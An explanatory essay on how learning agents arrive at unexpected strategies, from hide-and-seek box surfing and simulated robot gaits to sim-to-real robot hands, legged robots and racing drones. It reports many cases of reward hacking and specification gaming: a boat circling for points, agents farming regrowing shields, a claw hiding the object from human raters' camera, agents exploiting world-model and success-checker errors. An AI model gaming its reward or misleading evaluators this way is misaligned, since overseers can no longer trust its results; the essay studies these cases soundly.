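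Reports that a program surprised experts, and that they later adopted its strategies, often come from the people who built it. Tesauro described TD-Gammon's influence on backgammon, Brown that of Libratus on poker, and Silver that of AlphaGo on Go. They were well placed to know, and other players support parts of their accounts. But surprise fades as a strategy becomes familiar, and players who learned backgammon after 1995 were not surprised by splitting with a 2-1.

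## What experiments in simulated worlds show

Researchers who build their own simulated world can learn more about a strategy than a single match would show, because they can watch it develop over millions of games, then change a rule and see whether agents still use it. These worlds also tend to allow things their builders never intended, so an unfamiliar strategy may be a good idea or may depend on a mistake in the software.

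### Six rounds of hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. One to three hiders face one to three seekers in an arena with walls, rooms, two ramps and three to nine boxes, and the layout changes from game to game. The agents are spheres that can move in any direction, turn, grab objects, and lock objects so that only their own team can unlock them. They can see only what is in front of them and not blocked by an obstacle.

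A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers cannot move and no agent receives a reward. After that, each hider receives +1 at every step when all the hiders are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square loses 10. The agents learned by self-play without human examples, and they received no reward for using boxes or ramps.

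At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build forts by dragging boxes together or against walls and locking them. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to drag a ramp to the fort and jump in. Ten million games later, the hiders were using the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at this point, because the seekers could no longer move a ramp. But at about 380 million games, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the floor to the fort. The researchers called this box surfing. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before building their fort.

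This last defence only partly worked. The hiders' average reward kept falling after they learned it, probably because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock everything. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

Each strategy gave the other team a reason to learn the next one, since a ramp is of little use until there is a fort to enter. The sequence also depended on the arena. With random walls, all six stages appeared even with one hider and one seeker. Without walls, teams of varying size reached only four stages, and one hider against one seeker reached only two. In some of those simpler arenas, the hiders never built forts and instead ran around holding a box as a shield.

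### Forts, ramps and impossible forces

A child might think of building a fort, fetching a ramp or hiding the ramp, and all three rely on properties that real boxes and ramps have. Baker and colleagues did not have people play the game, so there is no human play to compare with, but nothing in the first four stages looks non-human. As AlphaGo Zero did with its corner sequences, these agents arrived at familiar ideas without human examples.

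Competition seems to have helped. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely visited. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, said these agents moved objects around with no apparent direction, while the hide-and-seek agents behaved in ways people could interpret. This judgement comes mostly from watching the agents, but measurements support it, since the exploring agents moved boxes less as the description of the world they were exploring became more detailed.

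Box surfing looks non-human because a person could not do it. An agent moves by applying a force to its own body, whether or not it is touching the ground. If it stands on a box and grabs it, the two move together, so the agent can push itself and the box along without touching anything else. A person standing on a crate has nothing outside the crate to push against. The fault was in the way the designers let the agents move, which allowed a force that could not exist. The simulator worked out the effects of that force correctly, although Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator.

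Other tricks used errors in the simulated physics. Hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards, according to OpenAI's video captions, as reprinted by the technology publisher Packt.

Hiders also learned to run away endlessly while holding an object as a screen. Dharna and colleagues write that hiders always won this way in the earliest versions of the arena, which had no boundary, but according to the captions this was rare. The researchers fixed the flaw with walls and the penalty for leaving the play area.

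### Testing what the hide-and-seek agents had learned

Baker and colleagues tested whether the agents had acquired general abilities or only habits that worked in this game. They reset the final layer of the trained networks and trained them further on five new tasks. For comparison, they did the same with networks trained to explore and with networks that had no earlier training.

The networks trained in hide-and-seek had a small advantage on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting place, locking four boxes in an order the agent had to discover, and putting boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the exploring networks at counting boxes that had moved out of sight. When building a shelter around a cylinder, they eventually performed as well as the untrained networks but learned slightly more slowly.

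The shelter result is the most surprising, because these agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skill was so mixed up with the rest of hide-and-seek that further training could not easily separate it. Networks from the first stage, before any agent had used a tool, did about as well on the two building tasks as networks from later stages. Memory for places did improve, and networks from the last stage were 20% better than those from the first at returning to where they had started.

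The agents built forts, but it would therefore be inaccurate to say that they had learned how to build in general. A strategy can be sensible and easy to recognise even if the agent can use it only in the setting where it learned it.

### A humanoid that moves on its hips

In a standard robotics test, a simulated humanoid must move forward as fast as possible, and the attempt ends if its torso drops below a set height. Ending the attempt early saves computing time and makes learning easier. Reinforcement learning scores an action by the rewards that follow it, so without this rule, ten seconds of good walking would score poorly if the robot then fell and wasted energy thrashing on the floor.

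The rule also excludes every way of moving close to the ground. It uses no human data, but it acts as a human prior because it steers the robot towards an upright gait. Batra and colleagues removed the rule to see what would happen, and Dharna and colleagues published their account.

They were not looking for a single fastest gait. Ordinary training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return J(π) and discards the rest. A search for varied behaviour also measures some feature of how each policy acts, m(π), and divides the possible values into cells. For each cell c, it looks for

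the policy with the highest J(π) among those for which m(π) falls in c

Here the feature was the proportion of time each foot touched the ground. Dividing each foot's scale into ten parts would give 100 cells. One might hold a normal walk, another a hop on the left foot, and another a slow shuffle with both feet always on the ground. Ordinary training would discard the shuffle because walking is faster, but the varied search keeps it, partly because a small change to a poor gait can lead to a good one that the search would otherwise miss.

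In a search by Batra and colleagues, a robot moved with both feet off the ground almost all the time. It immediately fell over, held its torso and hands in the air, and pushed itself forward with its hips. The researchers had assumed the search would find no way to move without either foot touching the ground. In a related search, a six-legged robot flipped over and travelled upside down.

The hip gait is a workable way to move that went unseen under the usual rule. It may be slower than walking, since the search keeps the best gait in each cell even if it is slow, and the account gives no speed. Some babies move in a similar way, shuffling along on their bottoms before they walk.

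Rewarding novelty has its own weakness, because an agent can keep earning the reward without exploring further. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent for the video game *Pokémon Red* that earned a reward whenever the screen looked unlike any it had stored. It left the first room quickly but then stayed in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new images. Peter Whidden, who built the agent, fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

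### Scores that reward the wrong thing

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to maximise this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. Those players were probably trying to win the race. Someone who cared only about points might have circled in the lagoon too, so the comparison is better evidence of a difference in goals than of a limit on what people can find.

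The flaw was that points for targets stood in for progress around the course. Google DeepMind (2020) uses the game to explain when rewards for intermediate steps change the best strategy and when they do not. They are safe if they have a particular form, called potential-based. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), such as the fraction of the course completed, and each move from s to s′ earns an extra reward of

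F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a game of T steps, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs, leaving only γᵀ·Φ(end) − Φ(start). If the designer sets Φ to zero at the end of the game, the total is −Φ(start), the same for every policy. The extra rewards can speed up learning, but they cannot make one strategy overtake another. A boat going in circles gives back on one side of the loop what it gained on the other. Targets that reappear have no such cancellation, so each lap earns more.

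OpenAI suggested other remedies, including training on human demonstrations, since nearly all people would try to finish the race. A later experiment in the game Minecraft shows that demonstrations do not always help. The agent first learned to imitate people in a huge collection of videos, then trained with rewards for obtaining items. It found that clicking on an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory made the item appear without being crafted. The item was useless, but the agent was still rewarded for it. Dharna and colleagues report that an agent trained only on the opening minutes of human games, in which players craft their tools properly, did not learn this exploit. Demonstrations seem to have helped only when they gave the agent a strong tendency to act as people do at the point where the exploit was available.

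The same kind of flaw appeared in a set of small battles based on StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit. Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields. One of the game's armies has shields that grow back, so the agents stopped short of killing its units, let the shields recover, and attacked again. This earned them extra points because the score didn't fall when the shields regrew. Dharna and colleagues say that the designers closed the loophole, but not how they did it. One way would be to deduct points for regrown shields, which would make the rewards cancel much as they do in the formula above.

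A person can also give a faulty score. In a 2017 experiment by a team that included Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, people compared pairs of short video clips of a simulated claw and chose the clip in which it came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to put the claw between the camera and the object, so that the claw only appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators had a single view and could not judge depth. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth.

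The claw agent could have learned to cover the object without any idea of deceiving someone. Clips in which the claw happened to cover the object won more comparisons, so training made that position more common. Covering an object is also much easier than grasping it, so the agent would have come across the false solution long before the real one.

### Gaps in the environment

An agent can avoid the task even when the score measures the right thing. In another StarCraft experiment, the researchers gave no reward for damage along the way. The agents learned to run out of the area where they controlled their soldiers. The game's built-in computer player, which was fairly good, then took over the soldiers and won battles for the agents. The reward rose steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight until they watched the battles. They then changed the boundary so that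 the built-in player could no longer take over.

A better reward would not have exposed this exploit, because the soldiers really were winning. The agents had found a good way to win battles while learning almost nothing about fighting, and a graph of their reward looked the same as it would have if they had learned to fight.

An agent can also train inside a world model, a neural network that predicts how an environment will change. This often takes less computation than running the environment itself. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built one in 2018 for the shooting game Doom. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, and another predicted the next list. A small controller then learned to play in this imitation of the game, where monsters throw fireballs at the player.

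During some runs, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, it moved in a way that made the fireball disappear. Neither is possible in the real game. The controller had reached situations unlike those the model had learned from, where the model's predictions were wrong. It could also read the model's internal memory, which made these errors easier to find. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model's predictions more random. This did not remove the errors, but the controller could no longer rely on a particular one, so policies that exploited them scored lower.

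A repaired environment may still contain undiscovered flaws. In the dungeon game NetHack, agents in one task have to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Earlier agents usually failed. A newer one, which received extra rewards for what a language model judged to be progress, succeeded 40% of the time without leaving the first level. It killed and ate a yellow mould, which causes hallucinations that make monsters change their appearance. When a monster happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted the task as complete. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers think the agent reached this rare part of the game because it explored better. An environment's record in earlier tests is therefore weak evidence of what a more capable agent will find in it.

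### Thirteen agents without a task

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, gave their agents no task. They left 13 agents alone for 30 hours each on a simulated island with raised platforms, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent was a copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.7 running in a coding assistant. It received text descriptions of its surroundings and replied with commands such as Jump, Place and Throw. The island and the agent's session reset every hour. Only the agent's workspace, including its written notes, carried over.

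The agents received no reward on the island and their networks didn't change, so this was not reinforcement learning, and anything they learned had to be in their files. Their instructions did give them some direction by describing them as curious, easily bored, and fond of exploring.

The agents built towers, climbed, drew figures with cubes and invented versions of bowling and basketball. Six of them also discovered that a block thrown mid-jump goes much higher than one thrown from the ground, because it keeps the speed of the jump. Cloos and colleagues had not known that this throw was possible. They had hidden a different technique for the agents to find, in which a hard throw of the rock creates new cubes.

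One agent investigated this by throwing blocks with the same settings from the ground and from the air, and comparing the heights. It then reasoned that if a block keeps the thrower's speed, a block thrown during a fall should travel less far, and found that it did.

The researchers then gave all 13 agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 newcomers, identical agents with empty notes. In one task, the agents had to throw a block onto the island's highest point, the Spire, without climbing any platform. Three of the 13 experienced agents failed, compared with more than half of the newcomers. In another, the experienced agents put an average of 10.3 objects on the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the newcomers.

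To test whether the notes made the difference, Cloos and colleagues erased every mention of the mid-jump throw from one agent's files. The agent then took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But when it was allowed to climb, it got more objects onto the Spire than before, apparently because it went back to carrying them, which was slower but more reliable. Erasing another agent's notes on making cubes cut the number of towers it built from six to two and left its other scores unchanged. These tests are stronger evidence than a match record because they link a single strategy to a specific result.

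The notes could also hurt performance. One agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. Its towers became taller once the researchers removed the claim. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and never stood on one during the 30 hours or the tests. Two experienced agents built towers of only four blocks, shorter than every newcomer's tallest tower.

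Spending 30 hours on the island helped on most tasks. No group spent that time practising set tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether free play was the best use of it. Begeek's *Des agents IA découvrent seuls des stratégies* (2026) reports that Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was impressed but thought there was still too little evidence about the thinking behind the behaviour.

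The mid-jump throw is not necessarily non-human just because it surprised the designers. Cloos and colleagues did not test people on the island. Players of the shooting game Counter-Strike routinely throw grenades in mid-jump to make them go further, and the language model's training text may have described this. The agents still had to discover that the trick worked on this island, and most did not.

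### Telling an exploit from a discovery

The designers had overlooked both box surfing and the mid-jump throw. In the real world, a thrown object also keeps the thrower's speed, but nobody can push a crate along while standing on it. To test whether a strategy depends on a suspected fault, researchers can correct the fault and see whether the strategy still works. If the hide-and-seek agents could push themselves only when touching the ground, box surfing would stop working, but building forts would still work.

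After correcting a fault in a simulated world, researchers can run the old agent there to see whether its strategy depended on the fault. They can also train a new agent there to see what it does instead, which may be the intended strategy or another exploit. The StarCraft researchers, for example, dealt with regrowing shields and the handover to the built-in player separately.

When a score may be faulty, researchers can check it by judging the same behaviour with a different measure. The boat in the lagoon does badly when judged by distance completed, and a second camera angle shows that the claw is holding nothing. This check works only if someone can say what the score was meant to measure, and the new measure may have faults of its own.

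A strategy is an exploit if it depends on a feature that got into the simulated world by accident rather than one that belongs to the task. A strategy that stops working after a change isn't necessarily an exploit, because every strategy depends on some feature of its world. In hide-and-seek, for example, agents would stop building forts if boxes couldn't be locked, but building forts is a legitimate strategy. The distinction is sometimes unclear because the designers haven't decided which features belong to the task.

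Baker and colleagues saw a similar case in a variant of their game in which hiders had to protect food from seekers. They expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time, when the seekers could not move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This broke no rules and did not rely on a physics error. People playing hide-and-seek would probably consider it cheating, but the researchers welcomed it as a sign that competition can produce complex behaviour. Whether it counts as an exploit depends on what the designers intended the preparation time for.

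The third check is to try the strategy in a new setting. The fireball trick fails as soon as the controller plays the real game. But a failure may come from the agent rather than the strategy. The hide-and-seek networks' earlier experience didn't help them build a shelter in a new task, though building shelters is still a good strategy. A fair test would have a person, or a newly trained agent, use the strategy in the new setting.

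### Twenty-six accounts

Many of these cases come from *AI Finds A Way*, in which Dharna and colleagues cover the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen of the 26 accounts are new, and the rest come from papers, interviews and blog posts, with some further details from the people involved. The collection is valuable because researchers usually fix a flaw and publish only the later results, leaving no record of the flawed version. The new accounts often include what the researchers first believed and what made them check again.

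The accounts are less reliable on details than on the main events. Some describe experiments from seven or eight years earlier. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI's post shows a browser game that it ran through its Universe software. They also include a case where an agent seemed to collude with the program setting its tasks, though they acknowledge that the researchers never fully worked out how. These problems don't cast doubt on whether the main events happened, and readers can check the best-known ones against the original publications.

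A collection of surprising cases cannot show how common such cases are. The 26 cases could have come from a few hundred experiments or from hundreds of thousands. Two similar cases also cannot support what Dharna and colleagues write after comparing the humanoid with the six-legged robot, that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception". The cases also differ in kind, and some, such as an evolved circuit that picked up radio signals, do not involve reinforcement learning.

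The true number of exploits could also be higher than the stories suggest, because researchers can report only the ones they notice. The StarCraft agents that handed over their soldiers had a normal-looking reward curve, so someone had to watch them play to discover the exploit. An exploit that produces plausible behaviour might never be noticed.

Estimating how often agents find a strategy requires a fixed set of runs and a record of all of them, including those in which nothing unusual happened. The island study meets this requirement on a small scale, and six of its 13 agents (46%) discovered the mid-jump throw. With so few agents, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 75%, and it applies to one model on one island.

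## What robots trained in simulation do in the real world

Most robots that learn by trial and error practise in a simulator, because physical robots are slow, they break, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. Running a policy trained in simulation on a physical machine is called sim-to-real transfer. It helps test whether a strategy relies on mistakes in the simulated physics. A trick that does, such as pushing a ramp through a wall, will fail on a real robot.

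### Training in many slightly different worlds

Every simulator is partly wrong. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) lists some of the errors in its simulation of a robot hand. The simulation turned the joints directly, while the real hand pulls them with tendons, and it treated soft surfaces as rigid. An agent trained in only one version of a simulator can come to depend on errors like these.

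The usual remedy is domain randomisation. The simulator draws new physical properties, ξ, for each attempt, and training maximises the average return over all of them:

E_ξ[ J_ξ(π) ]

Andrychowicz and colleagues varied the simulated weight of the robot hand and the object from half to one and a half times the normal value, friction by up to 30% and the object's size by up to 5%. They also added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes to approximate effects the simulator left out.

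Suppose a sound strategy succeeds 80% of the time in every version of the simulator, while a trick that needs one particular level of friction always succeeds in a tenth of the versions and never in the rest. An agent trained only in a version where the trick works will learn the trick, but one trained in all the versions will learn the sound strategy, because the trick's average success rate is only 10%.

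Randomisation can't remove a strategy that relies on an error present in every version of the simulation. Varying friction and weight would not have stopped box surfing in the hide-and-seek game, because in every version the agents could push themselves along without touching the ground. Giving an agent memory can also make randomisation less effective. Andrychowicz and colleagues gave their policy a memory so that it could adapt, and after it had handled a block for five seconds, that memory could be used to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. An agent that could recognise the versions where the trick works could use it only in those and succeed 82% of the time overall.

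Randomisation may also remove good strategies that need precise knowledge of friction or weight, so the remaining strategies can be more cautious than the best one for a particular robot. Engineers therefore measure the robot's properties where they can. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) describes a simulator that randomises many properties but matches its delays to those measured on the real robot.

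A strategy that works on a physical robot is stronger evidence than one seen only in simulation, but its success doesn't show that the reward measures the intended task. The simulated claw's trick of moving between the camera and the object would also fool someone watching a real claw through a single camera.

### A hand with five fingers

Dactyl, the system that Andrychowicz and colleagues built at OpenAI, controlled a robot hand with five fingers and 24 directions of joint movement. The hand held a block and had to turn it to a target orientation, then to another, until it dropped the block, took more than 80 seconds over one target or completed 50. The policy trained entirely in simulation, with the reward

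rₜ = dₜ − dₜ₊₁

where dₜ is the angle between the block's orientation and the target before the action, and dₜ₊₁ is the angle after it. The agent also received 5 for reaching a target and −20 for dropping the block. As with potential-based rewards, rocking the block back and forth earned nothing. Nothing in the reward mentioned fingers or grasps.

To see which kinds of variation mattered, the researchers trained five policies and ran each one ten times on the real hand.

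| Variation during training | Median number of targets reached | Best trial |
|---|---|---|
| All | 13 | 50 |
| All except sensor noise | 8.5 | 45 |
| All except physical properties | 2 | 7 |
| All except effects missing from the simulator | 2 | 16 |
| None | 0 | 6 |

The fully randomised policy reached a median of 50 targets in simulation, which means that much of its skill did not transfer to the real robot. Its ten real trials also ranged from 1 target to 50, and each row of the table comes from a single training run. Even so, the difference between a median of 13 and a median of 0 is large. Randomisation also increased the simulated experience needed to learn the task from about 3 years to about 100.

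The policy used many grasps that people use, including pinching the block with the fingertips, holding it between the thumb and two fingers, and wrapping the whole hand around it. It also moved its fingers one after another to turn the block, and used gravity to help. Andrychowicz and colleagues had used no human demonstrations. But the robot hand is modeled on a human one, which probably explains much of the resemblance, since four fingers and a thumb can hold a block in only a limited number of ways.

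One difference was that the policy tended to use the little finger for precise grasps, where people would use the index or middle finger. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest this is because the robot's little finger has one more direction of movement than its index, middle and ring fingers, whereas people's index and middle fingers are usually the more dexterous. If so, this non-human strategy comes from the design of the robot's hand, and a person with such a hand might do the same.

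The explanation is plausible, but the researchers only suggested it and did not test it. They could have locked the extra joint, trained again and counted how often the hand used the little finger. They did lock a wrist joint, because the hand often dropped the block when the wrist tilted. The median then rose to 28.5 targets, and the policy handled the block more deliberately and often used many of the human-like grasps. Changing a single joint can therefore change how a policy moves, which makes the mechanical explanation easier to believe.

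### A gripper that needs a wall

The influence of the body is easier to see in a robot with a simpler hand. In *Learning to Grasp the Ungraspable with Emergent Extrinsic Dexterity*, Zhou and Held (2022) gave a robot arm a gripper with two parallel fingers and asked it to pick up a large flat box in a bin. The box was too wide to grasp from above, so the gripper had to take it from the side, but the floor of the bin kept it from getting a finger underneath.

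In simulation, the agent learned to press its upper finger against the side of the box and push it against the wall of the bin until the box tilted. It then slid its lower finger into the gap, let the box drop onto that finger, and adjusted its position. Sometimes it stood the box on its edge instead. When the researchers removed the walls, training never produced a successful policy, and the agents pushed the box off the table.

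The reward had no term for using walls, but it did encourage the agent to move the box. It penalised the agent for its distance from the target grasp, and for as long as that grasp lay partly below the surface. Without the second penalty, agents more often stayed beside the box, as close as they could get to a grasp they couldn't reach. Zhou and Held had also put the box in a bin in the hope that the agent would use the walls, and the agent worked out how to do so.

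On a real arm, the policy picked up the object in 78% of 100 attempts across ten test cases. A policy trained without varied physics succeeded in 33%. The two policies used similar strategies, so randomisation made the same method more reliable here rather than replacing a trick with a sound method. The researchers had already noticed that the simulator sometimes produced unrealistic contacts, a source of tricks, and had manually changed its settings to calculate contact more accurately.

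A person might scoop up the box by rolling a finger underneath it. Zhou and Held explain that the gripper's fingers cannot move that way, and agents that tried scooping during training usually got stuck. The details of the strategy therefore result from how the gripper can move. Bracing an object against something is a familiar idea, and engineers had been programming robots to use their surroundings like this for years.

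Using walls and table edges to pick up objects can also help robots with better hands. *Dexterous Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Ungraspable Object via Extrinsic Dexterity* (2025) describes a robot with a multi-fingered hand that pushes objects to a wall or the edge of a table before picking them up. The researchers chose this two-stage plan themselves. The strategy in *DexDiff* (2024) also came partly from its designers, who told a vision-language model what walls and table edges are good for. Its real robot succeeded 73.75% of the time when it pushed objects to the edge and 45% when it pushed them to a wall, where small errors were more likely to ruin the attempt.

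### Walking, trotting and bouncing

Legged robots can be compared with animals as well as people. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a 12-kilogram, four-legged robot to move at a set speed while using little energy. Leaving out some constants, the reward at each moment was

r = −20·|v − v_target| − (sideways drift)² − (turning)² − 0.04·Σ τᵢ·ωᵢ + bonus

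Here v is the forward speed, τᵢ is the turning force at joint i and ωᵢ is how fast that joint turns. Force times speed is power, so the sum over the 12 joints estimates the energy the robot uses. The bonus rewards it for staying upright. The reward has no term for the order in which the feet should touch the ground.

The researchers trained a separate policy for each of three speeds. At 0.375 metres per second the robot walked, moving one foot at a time. At 0.9 metres per second it trotted, with diagonally opposite feet landing together. At 1.5 metres per second it bounced, spending about half of each cycle in the air. The same patterns appeared when the policies ran on the physical robot.

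Without the energy term, the simulated robots tapped their feet on the ground at high frequency. Fu and colleagues say this movement can burn out real motors and does not transfer to hardware. Simulated robots can tap rapidly without penalty unless the training objective includes one. Here, the energy term made the objective more realistic and the movement look more natural.

Fu and colleagues compared the learned gaits with a conventional controller that followed footstep patterns specified by hand. In simulation, the learned walk used 30.7 units of energy per metre, compared with 87.0 for the conventional controller, and the learned trot used 41.2, compared with 77.2. At the highest speed, the learned gait used almost as much energy as the conventional one, 90.7 compared with 93.9. The conventional controller did not try to save energy when it swung its legs, so these results are better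 evidence for optimising the whole movement than for any particular pattern of footsteps.

They also argue that the robot resembles a sheep. Biologists compare animals of different sizes using the Froude number,

F = v²/(g·h)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of the hip. For its walk, trot and bounce the robot had Froude numbers of 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110. Sheep change between their gaits at 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the number depends only on speed and hip height, and the researchers chose the target speeds. What the robot learned was which gait to use at each speed. Its fastest gait also differs from a gallop: it galloped for the first few seconds, then switched to landing on all four feet at about the same time.

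Fu and colleagues' method needs no predefined movements, but their set-up still favoured normal walking. An attempt ended if the robot's body dropped below 28 centimetres or tilted too far, and the joints could move only a limited distance from a standing pose. Like the height rule for the simulated humanoid that learned to move on its hips, these limits excluded crawling and rolling before training began. The ground also affected the robot's gait. All ten training runs on perfectly flat ground ended in unstable, unnatural gaits.

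The animal-like gaits are good evidence that the need to save energy favours moving this way in a four-legged body that has to stay upright. The robot trots and people don't, but this difference has little to do with how the robot learned, so a horse would be a fairer comparison than a human runner.

### Copying recorded movement

Many engineers do not leave the style of movement to the reward. They use a motion prior, which pays the agent for resembling recorded movements of a person or an animal. A simple version is

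r = r_task + w·exp(−k·‖q − q_ref‖²)

where q is the robot's joint angles and q_ref is the recorded angles at the same point in the movement. The second term is largest when the two match. The weight w sets how much resemblance is worth, and k sets how quickly the payment falls as the robot departs from the recording. As with the penalty for departing from human play, a large enough w can outweigh a gain on the task.

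A motion prior makes learning easier and usually produces movements that look natural. Fu and colleagues object that these movements aren't necessarily efficient for a robot whose weight and motors differ from the animal's. A prior also makes it harder to tell whether an animal-like gait suits the robot. A trot learned without examples probably suits the robot's body and task, but a trot learned from recordings of dogs may show only that the training worked.

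Robot hands now often learn from people in a similar way. *DexMimicAnything* (2026) describes training a hand on human demonstrations while varying the physics. Friction ranges from 0.2 to 1.0, and random forces grow stronger as training goes on. The demonstrations steer the hand towards human movements, and the randomisation makes those movements reliable on a real machine. A design like this is less likely than Dactyl's to produce something people don't do.

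Researchers can also teach a robot the movements first and use reinforcement learning to choose among them. Kim (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Financial News*, reports that researchers from Korea University, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) and South Korea's Agency for Defense Development built a four-legged robot that looks at stairs or logs and chooses whether to walk, run or leap. The robot, described in *Science Robotics* in July 2026, used reinforcement learning to adapt two gaits it had already learned, according to Hughes-Castleberry (2026) in *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs*. Its timing and choices came from training in varied terrain, but it already had the basic movements, so its leap over a log is weak evidence that reward alone would lead a robot to leap.

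Another KAIST robot, RAIBO2, shows why a performance record is weak evidence about strategy. It finished a marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds on one battery charge, as Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human*. Engineers measure efficiency by the cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance. RAIBO2's was 0.25, and Zhao (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reports that no four-legged robot had previously beaten the human figure of 0.37. The researchers had also given it lighter legs and better motor electronics, so its learned way of running explains only part of the result.

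### Racing drones

In drone racing, a person and a program can fly the same kind of aircraft, which removes much of the difference between their bodies. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a program that raced a small four-rotor drone through a course of seven gates. It raced against three champion pilots, who steered similar drones by watching video from an onboard camera. Swift won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. Its fastest race was half a second faster than the best human time.

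Swift trained in simulation, but its designers relied more on correcting the simulator than on varying it. They recorded real flights, measured how the drone's sensor readings and movements differed from the simulator's predictions, added those differences to the simulator and continued training.

Swift left the start about 120 milliseconds sooner than the human pilots on average, and it flew tighter turns. In a half-roll followed by a dive back through a lower gate, the pilots were faster at the beginning and end but slower overall. They also turned to face the next gate earlier than Swift did. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that training optimised Swift's flight over the whole course, while people plan about one gate ahead and like to keep that gate in view.

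If they are right, Swift's racing line is a strategy that pilots could copy. But Swift also measured its own acceleration, which a pilot standing on the ground cannot feel, and responded to what it sensed in about 40 milliseconds, compared with roughly 220 for an expert pilot. The pilot's longer delay may make it necessary to see the next gate early. Swift's camera was a disadvantage, supplying 30 images a second while the pilots' supplied 120. Separating strategy from control is as hard here as it was with Gran Turismo Sophy.

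In a 2023 paper in *Science Robotics*, Yunlong Song and colleagues, also in Zurich, compared reinforcement learning with optimal control, the standard engineering approach. Their optimal controller planned a path and then tried to follow it. The reinforcement learning agent had no path to follow and received a reward for progress through the gates. It flew faster, and the researchers concluded that it won because it optimised a better objective, not because it optimised the same one more thoroughly. After a disturbance, a controller that follows a path tries to return to it, even if a new path would now be quicker. Planning a path was a habit of engineers, and dropping it gave the agent more freedom, as dropping a human prior does.

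In April 2025 an autonomous drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former champions in a knockout event in Abu Dhabi. The result is further evidence that autonomous drones are fast outside the laboratory, but it does not show whether the drone flew differently from the champions or made the same turns with fewer mistakes.

In table tennis, a robot also faces an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot arm, trained partly in simulation, won 13 of 29 matches. It beat every beginner and about half of the intermediate players, but lost to all the advanced ones. It had trouble with backspin, which good players can produce at will, so a strategy that worked on a real table could still fail against an opponent who noticed this weakness.

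### Pushing instead of grasping

Engineers increasingly build robot controllers from vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They usually train these models to copy demonstrations. In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) added a stage of reinforcement learning and found that the robot sometimes stopped following the demonstrations.

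In one simulated task, a robot had to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasped the can, lifted it, carried it and put it down. After reinforcement learning, it pushed the can across the table instead. The researchers call this "pushcut", a shortcut by pushing. They saw the same change in two tasks that required placing one object to the left or right of another.

The reward was 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed, so pushing and grasping earned the same. For each starting situation, the robot made eight attempts, and training compared each attempt's reward Rᵢ with the rest of the group:

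Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean)/(standard deviation)

Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and those with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success has an Aᵢ of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If the robot pushes the can in both successful attempts and tries and fails to grasp it in the other six, training shifts it towards pushing. When all eight attempts have the same result, there is nothing to compare, so the method discards them.

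Li and colleagues also made the robot's actions more random during practice and removed the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy, which came from demonstrations. They removed the penalty partly because it might prevent new behaviour. Removing it amounts to setting λ, the weight of the human prior, to zero.

| Simulated task | After demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
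|---|---|---|
| Move can next to pot | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| Place object to the left | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| Place object to the right | 28.7% | 37.5% |

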